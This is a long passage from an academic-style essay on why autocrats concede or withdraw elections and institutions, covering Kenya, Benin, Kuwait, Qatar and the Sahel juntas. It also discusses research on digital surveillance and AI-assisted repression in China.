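
In November 1991, Kenya's donors met in Paris and withheld new aid for six months, asking for political as well as economic reform. About two weeks later, Kenya's parliament repealed the clause that banned opposition parties.

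Moi won the presidential election of December 1992 with 36 percent of the vote. His three main opponents, whose movement had split along personal and ethnic lines, together won about 63 percent. Under Kenya's rules, the winner needed only the most votes nationally and at least a quarter of the vote in five of the eight provinces. In Benin, Soglo had also won about 36 percent in the first round, but then had to face Kérékou in a run-off. Moi might still have won a run-off, because the losers' supporters did not all trust each other. But he would have needed many more votes, and his government, unlike Kérékou's, had kept control of the rules.

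Moi also had the support of the state. He once said that politics, unlike football, did not deserve a level playing field. Armed groups attacked communities thought to support the opposition, and Levitsky and Way list Kenya among the countries whose rulers left violence to people outside the security forces. This makes it harder for foreign governments to blame the ruler.

### Why donors' threats began to work

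Western governments had given Moi aid for years without insisting on elections. Dunning (2004), in *Conditioning the Effects of Aid*, argues that during the Cold War they could not have made such a demand believable. If an American official had threatened in 1985 to stop aid unless Moi legalised the opposition, Moi could have calculated that Washington would not risk losing its bases or driving him towards Moscow. Once the Soviet Union was no longer a rival, donors had much less to lose by cutting him off, so he had more reason to believe that they would.

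Dunning tested this by reanalysing data on aid and democracy in sub-Saharan Africa from 1975 to 1997. He found that aid had a small positive effect on democracy, but only towards the end of the Cold War and afterwards. *Aid Is Not Oil* (2015), which covers 1973 to 2010, similarly finds that, on average, aid made democratic change less likely only during the Cold War. After the Cold War, autocrats of particular strategic importance could still use aid to prevent change.

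African governments also lost other sources of money at about the same time, which weakens these comparisons. Mkandawire (2010) points to falling export prices, debt, the loss of private credit, and the end of the rivalry that had let governments play donors off against each other. A ruler might therefore have conceded because he was broke, whether or not he believed any threat about elections.

Kenya is good evidence for Dunning's argument, because Moi had resisted protests for more than a year and gave way within weeks of losing new aid. In Benin, the conference in Cotonou took place in February 1990, four months before France announced that it would tie aid to democratic reform, so that policy cannot have caused it. But Benin's lenders already had influence, because the government needed their money to pay its staff.

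### Protest and empty treasuries

Bratton and van de Walle, in *Democratic Experiments in Africa* (1997), put more weight on domestic causes. Rulers such as Kérékou had stayed in power by handing out jobs and favours. When the money ran out, people who depended on the state for income, such as students and civil servants, protested. They first demanded their grants and salaries, then blamed the ruler for the crisis and demanded a change of government. The ruler could not afford to buy them off and often could not rely on unpaid soldiers to stop them.

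This describes Benin almost step by step, but it describes Kenya less well, because the donors' decision produced the concession there, not the protests of 1990. The protests may still have mattered, because they gave the donors evidence that Kenyans wanted more parties, and an opposition movement was ready to use the new law.

The two explanations also overlap. Bratton and van de Walle accept that many rulers adopted democratic institutions to help their countries compete for aid. Levitsky and Way include Benin among the regimes hit especially hard by the end of the Cold War, so its empty treasury had partly foreign causes. *Did aid promote democracy* (2015) suggests another connection. Donors watched some kinds of aid, especially technical assistance, too closely for rulers to divert it easily to their supporters. With less money for patronage, rulers had to concede political rights to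 their opponents instead.

Foreign and domestic pressure can therefore work through the same shortage of money, but Kenya and Benin differed in who could end the shortage and on what terms. Kenya's donors could offer Moi new aid in return for a change in the law, which he could make without giving up the presidency. In Benin, Kérékou also had to satisfy people at home whom he could not pay.

### Leverage and linkage

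Levitsky and Way call a regime *competitive authoritarian* if opposition parties can seriously compete for power but the ruler's abuse of the state puts them at a large disadvantage. They counted 33 such regimes in 1995, up from a handful ten years earlier. They attribute the increase mainly to the end of the Cold War. Western governments demanded multiparty elections but often gave little attention to press freedom or fair access to money and television. A ruler could meet the demand by holding an election he was likely to win.

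Levitsky and Way explain what happened next by distinguishing two kinds of Western influence. *Leverage* is how vulnerable a government is to Western pressure, for instance because it needs aid. *Linkage* is how dense a country's ties are to the United States and the European Union through trade, travel, education, media and organisations. When linkage is high, many people in the country would suffer if it became isolated, and news of abuses quickly reaches Western governments. Where linkage was low, a ruler's survival depended more on having a strong party and state, as Way also argued about the colour revolutions.

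They followed 35 regimes from 1990 to 2008. Linkage was generally high in Eastern Europe and the Americas, and low in most of Africa and the former Soviet Union, so sorting their cases by region gives a rough picture:

| Region | Regimes | Became democratic | Rulers fell, but no lasting democracy | Rulers or chosen successors stayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Eastern Europe | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
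| Former Soviet Union | 6 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Africa | 14 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Asia | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Ten of the twelve regimes in the first two regions became democratic, compared with four of the twenty in Africa and the former Soviet Union. Linkage may not be the only reason, because the European Union made full democracy a condition of membership for Eastern European countries, and membership was a far larger reward than most aid donors could offer. Levitsky and Way reply that direct pressure has much more effect where linkage is high. In *International Linkage and Democratization*, they add that diplomatic pressure and conditions on aid were rarely enough alone to make a country democratic.

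Kenya fits their theory well. Donors had enough leverage to get an election but not a fair one, and Moi's party, held together by patronage, survived until a succession crisis. In the late 1990s the opposition leader Raila Odinga made a deal with Moi in return for police protection and a share of patronage. In 2002 Moi chose a loyal but weak candidate to succeed him. Odinga then led a mass defection from the government, and the ruling party lost the election.

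Levitsky and Way admit that they would not have predicted democracy in Benin, which had low linkage. They date its start to 2006 rather than 1991. Kérékou won back the presidency in 1996, and they count Benin as competitive authoritarian until he left office. Democracy was still not secure after 2006, and in 2019 the authorities let no opposition party stand in the parliamentary election.

### Why cheats invite observers

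Rulers who meant to cheat also began inviting foreign election observers. Hyde (2011), in *The Pseudo-Democrat's Dilemma*, found that international observers monitored more than 80 percent of the world's elections by 2006. Milošević, Lukashenka and Robert Mugabe of Zimbabwe all invited observers, who condemned all three for fraud.

Donors wanted to reward democratic governments but could not easily tell which ones were sincere. Hyde compares them to buyers of used cars, who will not pay full price because they cannot tell a good car from a bad one. The seller of a good car therefore looks for a way to prove its quality, such as a warranty. Similarly, leaders who expected to run a clean election could prove it by inviting observers, who would probably approve. As more of them did so, donors came to assume that any government that refused observers had something to hide. When Iran allowed no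 observers in 2009, politicians and newspapers around the world took this as a sign that the government had stolen the election.

A simple calculation shows why a cheat might take the risk. Let *G* be what a ruler gains from a favourable report, compared with refusing observers, and *L* what he loses from a critical one. If *d* is the chance that observers expose the fraud, he should invite them when

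(1 − *d*)*G* > *dL*.

If *G* is 100 and *L* is 50, a ruler should invite observers as long as the chance of exposure is below two-thirds. *L* gets smaller as donors become more convinced that only cheats refuse, because a ruler who refuses loses their approval anyway. But *L* can be very large, since a critical report can help start an uprising.

Demands from powerful countries are an alternative explanation that may account for some later invitations to election observers, but they explain the earliest ones less well. In 2002, President George W. Bush made observers' approval of Cuba's elections a condition for easing sanctions. But in 1958, the Cuban dictator Fulgencio Batista tried to invite observers from the United Nations and the Organization of American States, and both organisations refused to send any.

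Moi's experience fits Hyde's argument. He let in observers for the 1992 election. The Commonwealth's team could not call the whole process free and fair, but it thought many of the results reflected what voters wanted. Donors resumed aid the following year. Mixed reports like this make moderate cheating less risky for a ruler.

### Elections after coups

Foreign pressure also changed what officers did after seizing power. Before 1991, the leaders of most successful coups established lasting rule. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2013) found that competitive elections have followed most coups since then. The Monkey Cage's *Coups and democracy* (2012) reports that two-thirds led to such elections within five years. Countries that relied most on Western aid were the first to hold elections.

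*A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) explains why this pressure might also prevent coups. Suppose policies range from 0 to 100, with the ruler at 20 and the typical voter at 50. Officers who expect an election after a coup also expect policy to move to about 50. An officer who wants 40 gains, because 50 is closer to his wishes than 20 is. Officers who want 25 or 0 do better by leaving the ruler alone. Only officers closer to the voter than to the ruler still have a reason to stage a coup. Goemans reports that coups became rarer after 1992, though the end of superpower support for plotters may also have contributed.

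The argument works best if officers care mainly about policy and cannot control the election. General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, organised elections and handed over power, but first secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters. After the coup in Egypt, Sisi ran for president himself and won easily. An officer who expects to do the same loses little by promising a vote.

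### When the pressure fades

Western influence was weakening long before 2025. Levitsky and Way (2020) argue that the rise of China and Russia ended the West's dominance and the conditions that had pushed many governments towards competitive elections. In Dunning's terms, rulers could once again find another patron, so Western threats became less believable.

The United States then withdrew much of its own support. In January 2025 President Donald Trump froze most foreign aid, and by March his administration had cancelled 83 percent of programmes at USAID, the agency that had paid for much of America's democracy work abroad. USAID closed in July. The government also withheld money from the National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation that Congress funds, and the foundation sued. Two American organisations that observe elections, the National Democratic Institute and the International Republican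 Institute, laid off many staff.

In July 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told US diplomats to avoid commenting on the fairness or legitimacy of foreign elections unless the United States had a clear and compelling interest. The US government still used its influence. Before Honduras voted that November, Trump endorsed a candidate and suggested that American support depended on his winning. After the killings in Tanzania, the State Department announced a review of relations with the government. A ruler may still fear American pressure, but has less reason to think that a clean election will prevent it.

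There is little sign so far that rulers have dropped elections because of these changes. Cameroon, Ivory Coast, Tanzania and Guinea all held presidential elections in the last three months of 2025, and Uganda held one in January 2026. The incumbent won each time. The juntas of the Sahel have put off elections, but they had broken with Western donors before the cuts.

It is too early to conclude much from this. Most rulers face a national election only every few years, and European governments still give aid and send observers. Rulers may also keep elections for domestic reasons, as most did in the 1970s. If foreign approval mainly explains why rulers let opposition parties compete, then as the pressure fades they should first exclude serious rivals while still holding the vote.

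Rulers may also keep inviting observers. In the calculation above, halving both *G* and *L* leaves the ruler's decision unchanged, and having fewer trained observers lowers the chance of exposure. Rulers can choose friendlier observers, too. The share of elections with foreign observers could therefore stay high even as a favourable report becomes easier to get.

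## Kuwait, Qatar and the Sahel juntas: rulers who closed institutions

Most rulers have kept holding elections as foreign pressure has faded, but between 2024 and 2026 five rulers closed institutions altogether.

| Country | What the ruler ended | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Kuwait | The elected parliament, in May 2024, for up to four years | No assembly |
| Qatar | Elections to the advisory council, in November 2024 | An appointed council and municipal elections |
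| Niger | All political parties, in March 2025 | An appointed consultative council |
| Mali | All political parties, in May 2025 | An appointed legislature |
| Burkina Faso | All political parties, in January 2026 | An appointed legislature |

A ruler might close an institution because it has come to constrain him, because it has become useless, or because foreign approval is no longer worth the trouble of keeping it. Closing a parliament for the first reason is evidence that parliaments can shift power, and for the second, that some of them never did.

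### A strong parliament in an oil state

For six decades Kuwait had the most powerful parliament in the Gulf, which counts against the idea that oil money lets rulers do without parliaments. The emir appointed the prime minister and cabinet without parliament's approval, so voters could not remove their rulers. But elections were free and fair, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Emir Giveth, the Emir Taketh Away* (2024), and members of parliament questioned ministers and brought down cabinets. Kuwait went through 46 cabinets and 21 elections in 62 years.

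Removing a minister took fewer votes from elected members than passing a law the ministers opposed, which helps explain why MPs attacked ministers so often. Parliament had 50 elected members, and about 15 ministers also sat and voted in it. If all 65 voted and the ministers opposed a bill, it needed the support of 33 elected members to pass. Ministers could not take part in votes of no confidence, so 26 elected members were enough to remove one of them.

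Kuwait's rulers first accepted this parliament because they feared Iraq, which claimed their country. Orient XXI's *Kuwait. Parliament’s suspension jeopardizes an exception in the Gulf* explains that Emir Abdullah al-Salim wanted the constitution of 1962 to make Kuwait look legitimate while it sought diplomatic recognition. Kuwait's merchants were also demanding a role in politics. Political scientist Michael Herb's *The Wages of Oil* (2014), which compares Kuwait with the United Arab Emirates, also traces the strong parliament to the Iraqi threat. The Emirates are rich in oil too but have never had a parliament like Kuwait's, so oil cannot explain the difference.

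Kuwait's emirs suspended parliament twice, from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and both times had to bring it back. In 1989 former MPs campaigned in *diwaniyas*, the rooms in private houses where Kuwaiti men meet to talk, for parliament's return. The emir offered a weaker council instead. Iraq invaded in August 1990, and the exiled ruling family needed its citizens' support to recover the country. Kuwaitis made the return of parliament one of their main demands.

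### The suspension of May 2024

Meng and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" that threatens rulers who share power through institutions. A small concession can grow until the ruler has given away more money and influence than he intended. Meng and colleagues do not apply the idea to Kuwait, but it fits well.

Until the 2000s, Kuwait's parliament merely endorsed the ruling family's choice of crown prince. In 2006 Sabah al-Ahmad became emir by getting parliament to declare Saad al-Abdullah unfit to rule. After that, princes who hoped to become emir sought MPs' support and used them against each other. In 2009 MPs questioned a prime minister for the first time. Later they refused to pass a law to let the government borrow abroad, so the government had to draw on a fund meant for future generations.

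Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah, who had a background in security and intelligence, became emir in December 2023. He attacked the government and parliament in his inaugural speech. In February 2024 the speaker deleted an MP's remark about that speech from the record, parliament voted to overrule the speaker, and the emir dissolved parliament. In April voters re-elected 39 of the 50 previous members. The emir then postponed the first session by four weeks. Forty MPs met anyway, but the government stayed away and the meeting ended within minutes. MPs also tried to influence the choice of ministers.

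On 10 May, four days before the new session, the emir dissolved parliament again and suspended seven articles of the constitution for up to four years. One of these articles required an election within two months of a dissolution, and another barred suspending the constitution except under martial law. The emir and the cabinet took over parliament's powers (Merlin 2024, *Kuwait's monarch dissolves parliament and suspends constitutional provisions*).

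The emir gave his reasons in a speech, which appears in The Times Kuwait's *Kuwait’s National Assembly dissolved, constitution articles suspended for four years*. He complained about corruption, wasteful spending proposals and threats against ministers, and accused MPs of intruding on his right to choose the prime minister, the cabinet and the crown prince. Three weeks later he named a crown prince without the parliamentary vote the constitution requires. He chose Sabah Khaled al-Hamad al-Sabah, a former prime minister who had clashed repeatedly with parliament.

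This is strong evidence that parliament had become a real constraint. The emir complained about powers that MPs had used, and as soon as he had suspended parliament he made an appointment it might have blocked. Few people resisted this time, which also fits Boix and Svolik's model, in which a ruler drops power-sharing once his allies can no longer threaten him. Iraq was no longer a threat to Kuwait's existence, and many Kuwaitis envied their neighbours' faster growth. In a survey just before the suspension, 66 percent agreed that parliament hindered the government, but the same share thought its oversight important, so they were not asking the emir to abolish it. The arrest of three former MPs may also have discouraged criticism.

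By late 2026 parliament had still not returned, and the authorities were prosecuting its former members. On 5 September Kuwait's highest appeal court sentenced several of them to prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026). One of them, the opposition politician Musallam al-Barrak, received three years while abroad. The charges included spreading false news and challenging the emir's powers. Some cases concerned posts that criticised a compulsory programme to collect citizens' fingerprints and face scans. An MP could once have raised such complaints with the interior minister in parliament.

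A decree in August also took away naturalised citizens' right to vote or stand for election (Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026)). Parliament had passed a reform giving them political rights in 1994. The decree is weak evidence that an election is coming, since a government that had ruled out elections for good would have little need to decide who may vote. The four years end in May 2028.

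### Qatar votes to stop voting

Qatar's Shura Council had never troubled its ruler in this way. Under the constitution of the early 2000s, voters were to elect 30 of the council's 45 members, but the government put off the first election until October 2021. Only "original" citizens, whose families had settled in Qatar before 1930, could take part. This barred members of the Al Murrah, a large Bedouin tribe with historical ties to Saudi Arabia, from voting, and there were protests.

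On 15 October 2024 the emir, Tamim bin Hamad al-Thani, proposed a return to appointing the whole council. All 45 members, including the elected ones, approved the change on 28 October. The referendum followed eight days later. International IDEA's *Stability or Elections* gives turnout as 84 percent. The change won 89 percent of all ballots, or 90.6 percent of the valid ones. The constitution now requires only that the council have at least 45 members, whom the emir appoints by decree. Naturalised citizens may sit on it and become ministers. Qatar still holds municipal elections, as it has since 1999.

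The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Unconstitutional referendum revokes citizens’ right to political participation* (2024) objects that the constitution permits changes to citizens' rights only if they extend those rights. The emir presented the amendments as making citizens more equal, but he could also have done that by letting naturalised Qataris vote.

He explained his decision in a speech that Qatar Living published in translation. He said he had called the election as an experiment, against the advice of many loyal citizens, because he did not want to leave part of the constitution unused. Candidates had then competed within families and tribes, and he feared for the country's unity. He also said the council was "not a representative parliament in a democratic system" and would have the same powers with appointed members.

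If that is right, the emir probably ended elections mainly because they did little for him, and partly because they raised tribal tension. They might have shown him which families had the most support, but he seems to have valued this information less than peace between the tribes.

The emir may also have held elections partly to win foreign approval. Hürriyet Daily News' *Qatar votes overwhelmingly to scrap legislative polls* notes that the 2021 election came a year before Qatar hosted the football World Cup, when the country was under intense international scrutiny. The vote to scrap elections came in 2024, after the tournament. The timing is suggestive, but there is no direct evidence that foreign opinion influenced either decision.

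The council opened a new session in October 2026. Gulf Times' *Shura opens new session, elects committee heads* (2026) reports that the heads of all six committees were elected unopposed, and that the speaker praised members for an average committee attendance of 87.37 percent.

### What oil changes

In Gandhi and Przeworski's theory, dictators concede more on policy when they need people's cooperation to produce wealth. The Gulf is a natural place to test this because its governments get most of their money from oil and gas, and foreign workers do much of the other work. Only about 13 percent of Qatar's population are citizens.

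Oil should reduce a ruler's need for citizens' cooperation without removing the danger of revolt. Suppose two rulers each collect 100 a year. The first gets 90 from oil and 10 from taxing people's work, and the second gets 10 from oil and 90 from taxes. If discontented citizens work half as much, the first ruler loses 5 and the second loses 45, so the second has much more reason to offer them a say over policy. But if citizens can also start a revolt that has a one in ten chance of wiping out the ruler's income, each ruler's expected loss from revolt is 10. Oil money can pay for police and public jobs, which lower the danger of revolt, but it also makes power more worth seizing.

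Kuwait's history fits this distinction. Its rulers accepted a parliament in 1962, and again after the Iraqi invasion, because they feared losing the country, not because they needed citizens to work harder. Oil cannot explain the timing of the suspension, since Kuwait already relied on oil income when it restored parliament in 1981 and 1992. By 2024, Kuwait had a new emir, Iraq was less of a danger, and the public had less patience with parliament. Qatar fits the theory better, because its emir neither needed citizens' labour nor faced much of a threat from them. But he had the same oil and gas income in 2021, when he held the election.

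Oil may matter more for the kind of bargain that remains after a ruler closes an institution. Meng and colleagues call the public jobs given to Gulf citizens a pure transfer, not power-sharing. They compare such transfers with a model by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and others, in which a ruler and a challenger compete for supporters by offering them benefits. The winner can drop any supporter when the next round starts, so having received money once gives supporters no power to demand it again.

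Until 2024 Kuwaitis received benefits from the state and also elected MPs who could block a loan or remove a minister. To take back control, an emir had to suspend the constitution in public. This was power-sharing in Meng and colleagues' sense, but it was weak because parliament had no means of its own to stop him. Parliament came back after the first two suspensions because citizens campaigned for it or the ruling family needed them. Kuwaitis can still receive salaries and subsidies, but they have lost their main legal means of defending these benefits.

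Gandhi and Przeworski's theory does not predict that every ruler without oil will share power. The Sahel's military rulers, for example, abolished parties even though they need both cooperation and protection from revolt. They govern some of the world's poorest countries and are fighting Islamist insurgents.

### The Sahel's parties

By September 2026, Assimi Goïta had governed Mali for nearly six years without an election (allAfrica, *Mali*, 2026). In April 2025 his government organised a national political conference, which nearly all parties boycotted. The conference recommended making him president for a renewable five-year term and dissolving the parties. Mali then had its first major anti-government protests since 2021, according to ARTICLE 19 (2025).

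The demonstrators gathered on 3 May. On 12 May the appointed legislature, the National Transition Council, voted by 130 to 2 to repeal the laws on parties and the political opposition (WAVN's *Mali Dissolves All Political Parties in Major Reform of Political System*). Goïta dissolved the parties by decree the next day. Politicians who held public posts through a party could keep those posts if they stopped representing the party, which gave them a reason not to resist.

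Niger's ruler, General Abdourahamane Tiani, had dissolved the country's parties in March, when he took the oath for a five-year term. In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré at first only suspended party activity after his coup in September 2022. Human Rights Watch's *Burkina Faso's Junta Pulls the Plug on Political Life* (2026) reports that he had promised a return to civilian rule, but extended his own rule by five years in May 2024. In April 2025 he said that Burkina Faso was "no longer in a democracy" but in a revolution. His government dissolved the parties on 29 January 2026 and took their assets. On 9 February the appointed assembly unanimously repealed the laws governing them (Timbuktu Institute's *Burkina Faso* (2026)).

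Officials in Mali and Burkina Faso said that there were too many parties, more than a hundred in Burkina Faso, and that they divided citizens. This does not explain why the governments dissolved all of them, since they could have raised the requirements for registering a party. In April 2026 Burkina Faso also dissolved 118 charities and associations, citing only existing law (Amnesty International (2026)). Its government seems to have objected to independent organisations in general.

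The juntas' loss of interest in foreign approval explains much of why they abolished parties. All three had broken with France and turned to Russia first. After rebels and jihadists attacked the centre of Mali's government in April 2026, Goïta relied on increased support from Moscow, according to Africa Intelligence's *Iyad ag Ghali's coalition and Goïta brace for a decisive showdown* (2026). A ruler with such a patron has less need to promise elections to Western donors, and without elections he has little use for parties.

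But the break with the West does not explain when the parties were abolished, because Burkina Faso's parties lasted three more years after it. It did not make abolition necessary either, because Mamady Doumbouya, who seized power in Guinea in 2021, faced the same weakening of Western pressure and still held an election.

In Mali the parties may also have been a threat, because they could bring people onto the streets even though they had no power over policy. The conference had recommended dissolving them before the protests, but the protests may have hastened the decree. Burkina Faso's parties had been unable to campaign for more than three years and can hardly have constrained Traoré. He probably dissolved them because he had no use for them, and because a suspended party could have revived quickly if he ever had to allow an election.

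### Why keep an appointed assembly?

All five rulers are monarchs or soldiers, and Seeberg found that such rulers hold elections less often than civilians do. The five could rely on a family or an army instead of a party. On 24 November 2026, for example, Goïta met the chiefs of staff and the heads of the security services to review the war (Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026)).

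Four of the five rulers kept an assembly anyway. The Sahel juntas also extended theirs across borders, and in June 2026 Traoré received the heads of the three countries' assemblies in Ouagadougou (Le Sahel's *Visite de travail du président du Conseil Consultatif de la Refondation* (2026)). Mali's government still submits its accounts to the National Transition Council. In October 2026 the cabinet approved a bill for this purpose, which put 2025 revenue 3.5 percent above the forecast (*Communiqué du Conseil des ministres du vendredi 23 octobre 2026* (2026)).

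Appointed assemblies can still provide posts for supporters and turn the ruler's decisions into law, and their members can declare their loyalty at difficult moments. After events on the night of 28 August 2026, Niger's consultative council condemned what it called an attempt to weaken the republic's institutions (Le Sahel, *Evènements de la nuit du 28 au 29 août 2026*, 2026). But the ruler learns little from such support, because the members owe him their seats.

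Foreign governments have done little to punish the juntas for abolishing parties. Senegal, which chairs the West African bloc ECOWAS, has promised to restore dialogue with the three countries, which left the bloc in January 2025. Senegal's foreign minister visited Niger's prime minister on 6 November 2026 (ActuNiger).

Kuwait's emir went furthest, since he kept no assembly at all. Parliament had been useful to him because for years the government could blame it for slow reforms and delayed building projects, and two-thirds of Kuwaitis agreed that it was at fault. If the projects stall now, Kuwaitis can blame only the emir and the ministers he appointed.

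## Digital surveillance in China: does better information replace co-optation?

Kuwait's emir closed his parliament, but China's leaders have kept their people's congresses while building one of the most extensive surveillance systems in the world. Rulers may make concessions to large groups partly because they do not know who their most determined opponents are. If so, a ruler who can identify those opponents might concede less.

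### Arresting a few or satisfying many

Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* develops this argument for stable dictatorships that cannot fund themselves from oil or similar revenues. Xu divides a government's opponents into radicals, who are likely to organise a protest, and moderates, who may join one. A large protest usually needs both, so the government can prevent it by arresting the radicals or by keeping the moderates content.

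The police cannot arrest radicals without knowing who they are, and people who fear punishment hide their views. Mass arrests avoid this problem but can provoke the revolt they are meant to prevent. Paying radicals to stay quiet is expensive, and it is unreliable because either side can later break the deal. A government with poor information therefore tends to spend money on welfare and other public goods that reach everyone.

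Suppose a town has 10,000 discontented people, 20 of them radicals. A clinic that costs 1 million yuan would keep the moderates from protesting, and each arrest costs 10,000 yuan. If the police can narrow their suspects down to 200 people, arresting them all costs 2 million yuan, so the clinic is cheaper. If surveillance shortens the list to 40, the arrests cost 400,000 yuan and the government can do without the clinic. Xu therefore expects better surveillance to bring more arrests and fewer public goods.

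### The Golden Shield Project

In 1998, China's Ministry of Public Security proposed the Golden Shield Project, a national digital surveillance system. The first phase, which ended in 2005, linked databases of residents to ID scanners in hotels, internet cafés, stations and airports. If a petitioner on the police blacklist buys a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerts the local police, who can stop the journey. The project also included software that searches websites and social media for signs of unrest.

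The second phase added street cameras and, later, facial recognition. The ministry introduced the cameras in three waves, which took effect in 2008, 2010 and 2012. The waves covered about 660 of China's roughly 3,000 counties and urban districts.

Because some places got the system earlier than others, Xu could use a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose security spending rises from 10 to 15 million yuan in a county with the system and from 8 to 12 million in one without it. Since the first county already spent more, the method compares the increases, 5 million and 4 million, which suggests that the system added 1 million. This is right only if spending in the two counties would otherwise have risen by the same amount, so Xu checked that counties with and without the system had followed similar trends beforehand.

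The estimates compare places that had the system with places that did not:

| Outcome | Phase | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Security spending | First | 3.6 to 11.6% higher |
| Welfare spending per county | First | 31 million yuan lower |
| Agricultural spending per county | First | 10 million yuan lower |
| Education spending | First | No clear effect |
| Political arrests per county per year | Second | About 0.1 more |
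| Hospital beds | Second | 2.4% fewer |
| Grain production | Second | 4.7% lower |
| Welfare centres, school enrolment | Second | No clear effect |

The negative figures mean that spending grew less than elsewhere, not that it fell. Xu doubts that this happened because counties spent more on the police and had less left for welfare, since the shortfall in welfare, education and agriculture was about 60 percent larger than the extra spending on security.

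The increase in arrests is large relative to the average of 0.13 per county per year, but it amounts to only about 60 extra arrests a year across all the counties with cameras. The true number is probably higher, because the data include only political prisoners that human rights groups had heard about. By 2017 the difference between the two groups of counties had disappeared. The police may have already arrested most of the active dissidents, or people may have learned to avoid surveillance.

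The evidence that surveillance increased repression is stronger than the evidence that it replaced co-optation. The spending data end in 2007, only two years after the first phase. The places counted as finishing early are also those whose police the ministry honoured for their work on the project, and enthusiastic police departments might have spent more anyway. That probably does not explain the whole increase, because spending still rose by 6.9 percent when Xu reweighted the comparison group to match the early finishers' previous spending.

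Farm output is a doubtful measure of co-optation. Xu argues that city cameras could not have made rural spending more efficient, so lower output must mean that the government was doing less for farmers. But it is also unclear why city cameras would lead officials to do less for farmers. Output may have fallen because the counties chosen for cameras were losing farmland to construction faster than others.

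The study also does not measure the use of legislatures or elections. China had people's congresses throughout the period, whether or not cameras were in use. A government that provides fewer hospital beds because it can identify its opponents may still want a congress where ministries can bargain and business people can hold seats.

### Facial recognition after unrest

More recent evidence suggests that officials buy surveillance in response to unrest and that it works to some extent. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They compared these with police contracts for facial recognition in each prefecture, the level of government above the county.

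When a prefecture had about 18 more incidents of unrest (one standard deviation), purchases in the next quarter rose by roughly 0.7 contracts (about 0.2 standard deviations), compared with an average of 1.7 per quarter. To check that unrest was the cause, the researchers looked only at unrest they could predict from local weather, such as thunderstorms, and from whether there was unrest elsewhere in China. The estimated effect was then larger.

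Measuring whether facial recognition reduces unrest is harder, because places with more unrest buy more of the technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore studied the effect of weather that favours unrest. Such weather caused less unrest in prefectures whose police had already bought more facial recognition than in other prefectures. Purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference. Police forces that bought more of the technology also later hired fewer officers.

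Beraja and colleagues' results support the part of Xu's argument about controlling opponents, but not the part about spending less on everyone else, because they did not examine whether officials who bought facial recognition made fewer concessions to protesters. They also do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

### Adding to older methods

In *Digital Repression in Autocracies*, Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright (2020) found that when a dictatorship increased its use of digital repression, torture and political killings increased too. They used data on dictatorships from 2001 to 2017, combining measures of internet filtering and shutdowns with measures of how governments monitor, censor and block social media. If surveillance let rulers rely less on co-optation, one might have expected them to rely less on violence as well.

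One reason may be that surveillance shows the security forces whom to attack. According to reports in 2019, the Egyptian government had put software on dissidents' phones to read their messages and track their contacts. The authorities had arrested at least 33 opposition figures as a result.

This does not contradict Xu, who also found more repression. Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital methods replace violence, not whether they replace welfare or seats in parliament. They also suggest that technology can help with co-optation. A Chinese city with detailed data on its residents can deliver services more efficiently and withhold some from government critics. Benefits that officials can take away from one person are a stronger incentive to behave than a clinic open to everyone. Surveillance might therefore change the form of co-optation instead of reducing it, which Xu could not rule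 out.

Frantz and colleagues also found that a substantial increase in digital repression lowered the chance of at least one protest in a given year by 4 to 6 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. Preventing protests matters more to dictators than it once did. Before 2001, coups brought down about twice as many dictatorships as protests did, but of the dictatorships that fell between 2001 and 2017, protests brought down 23 percent and coups about 9 percent. The recent percentages describe only about 40 regimes, however, and Frantz and colleagues found no clear evidence that a dictatorship became more likely to survive when it increased its digital repression.

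Opponents can use new technology too, but it may still help the government more. Dragu and Lupu (2020), in *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights*, model a government that tries to stop an opposition group before it can organise. New technology makes both repression and organising easier. The government responds to more opposition effort with more repression, but more repression discourages the opposition from trying. In the model, technological progress therefore leads to more repression and a better chance of preventing a protest movement.

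### Fear spoils the data

Surveillance depends on people revealing something about themselves, which they have less reason to do when they fear punishment. Wintrobe's dictator's dilemma may therefore also apply to digital surveillance. In *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, the political scientist Eddie Yang argues that repression removes the information used to train AI to recognise dissent. If angry citizens write the same cautious posts as contented ones, a program analysing the posts cannot tell the two groups apart.

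Yang tested this on censorship. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he used 10 million posts from the Chinese social media site Weibo and a model that a Chinese company used to judge how politically sensitive a post was. The abstract of his paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?*, reports that AI censored less accurately where there had been more censorship and repression. Accuracy fell most during crises, when people began to say what they really thought and the government most needed to understand them.

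More data of the same kind did not easily solve the problem, but data from freer countries helped. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and a co-author discuss how such data can improve AI that dictatorships use for repression. The Carnegie Endowment sees limits to this remedy, because people on Chinese platforms use coded language that differs from political discussion on Western ones. AI has improved a great deal since Yang's experiment, and current models, which learn from enormous amounts of foreign text, are probably better at recognising coded criticism. They still cannot detect criticism that citizens are too afraid to write.

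The problem is also less serious for other kinds of surveillance. Police can use the Golden Shield system to stop a known petitioner at a railway station without knowing the person's current opinions. Yang's results are therefore better evidence of AI's limits in measuring public opinion than of its limits in tracking people the police already suspect.

Surveillance may also change what people do in public. Using a formal model, Nandong finds in *State surveillance and collective dissent* that surveillance can encourage protest by giving citizens a way to draw the government's attention to a problem. But if people coordinate their protests for this purpose, the government learns less about what each person thinks.

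### Ten threats among a million people

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) make a different objection in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. A system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold for raising an alarm. If the threshold is low, the police harass many harmless people and create new grievances, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the *calibration dilemma* and argue that better AI cannot remove it.

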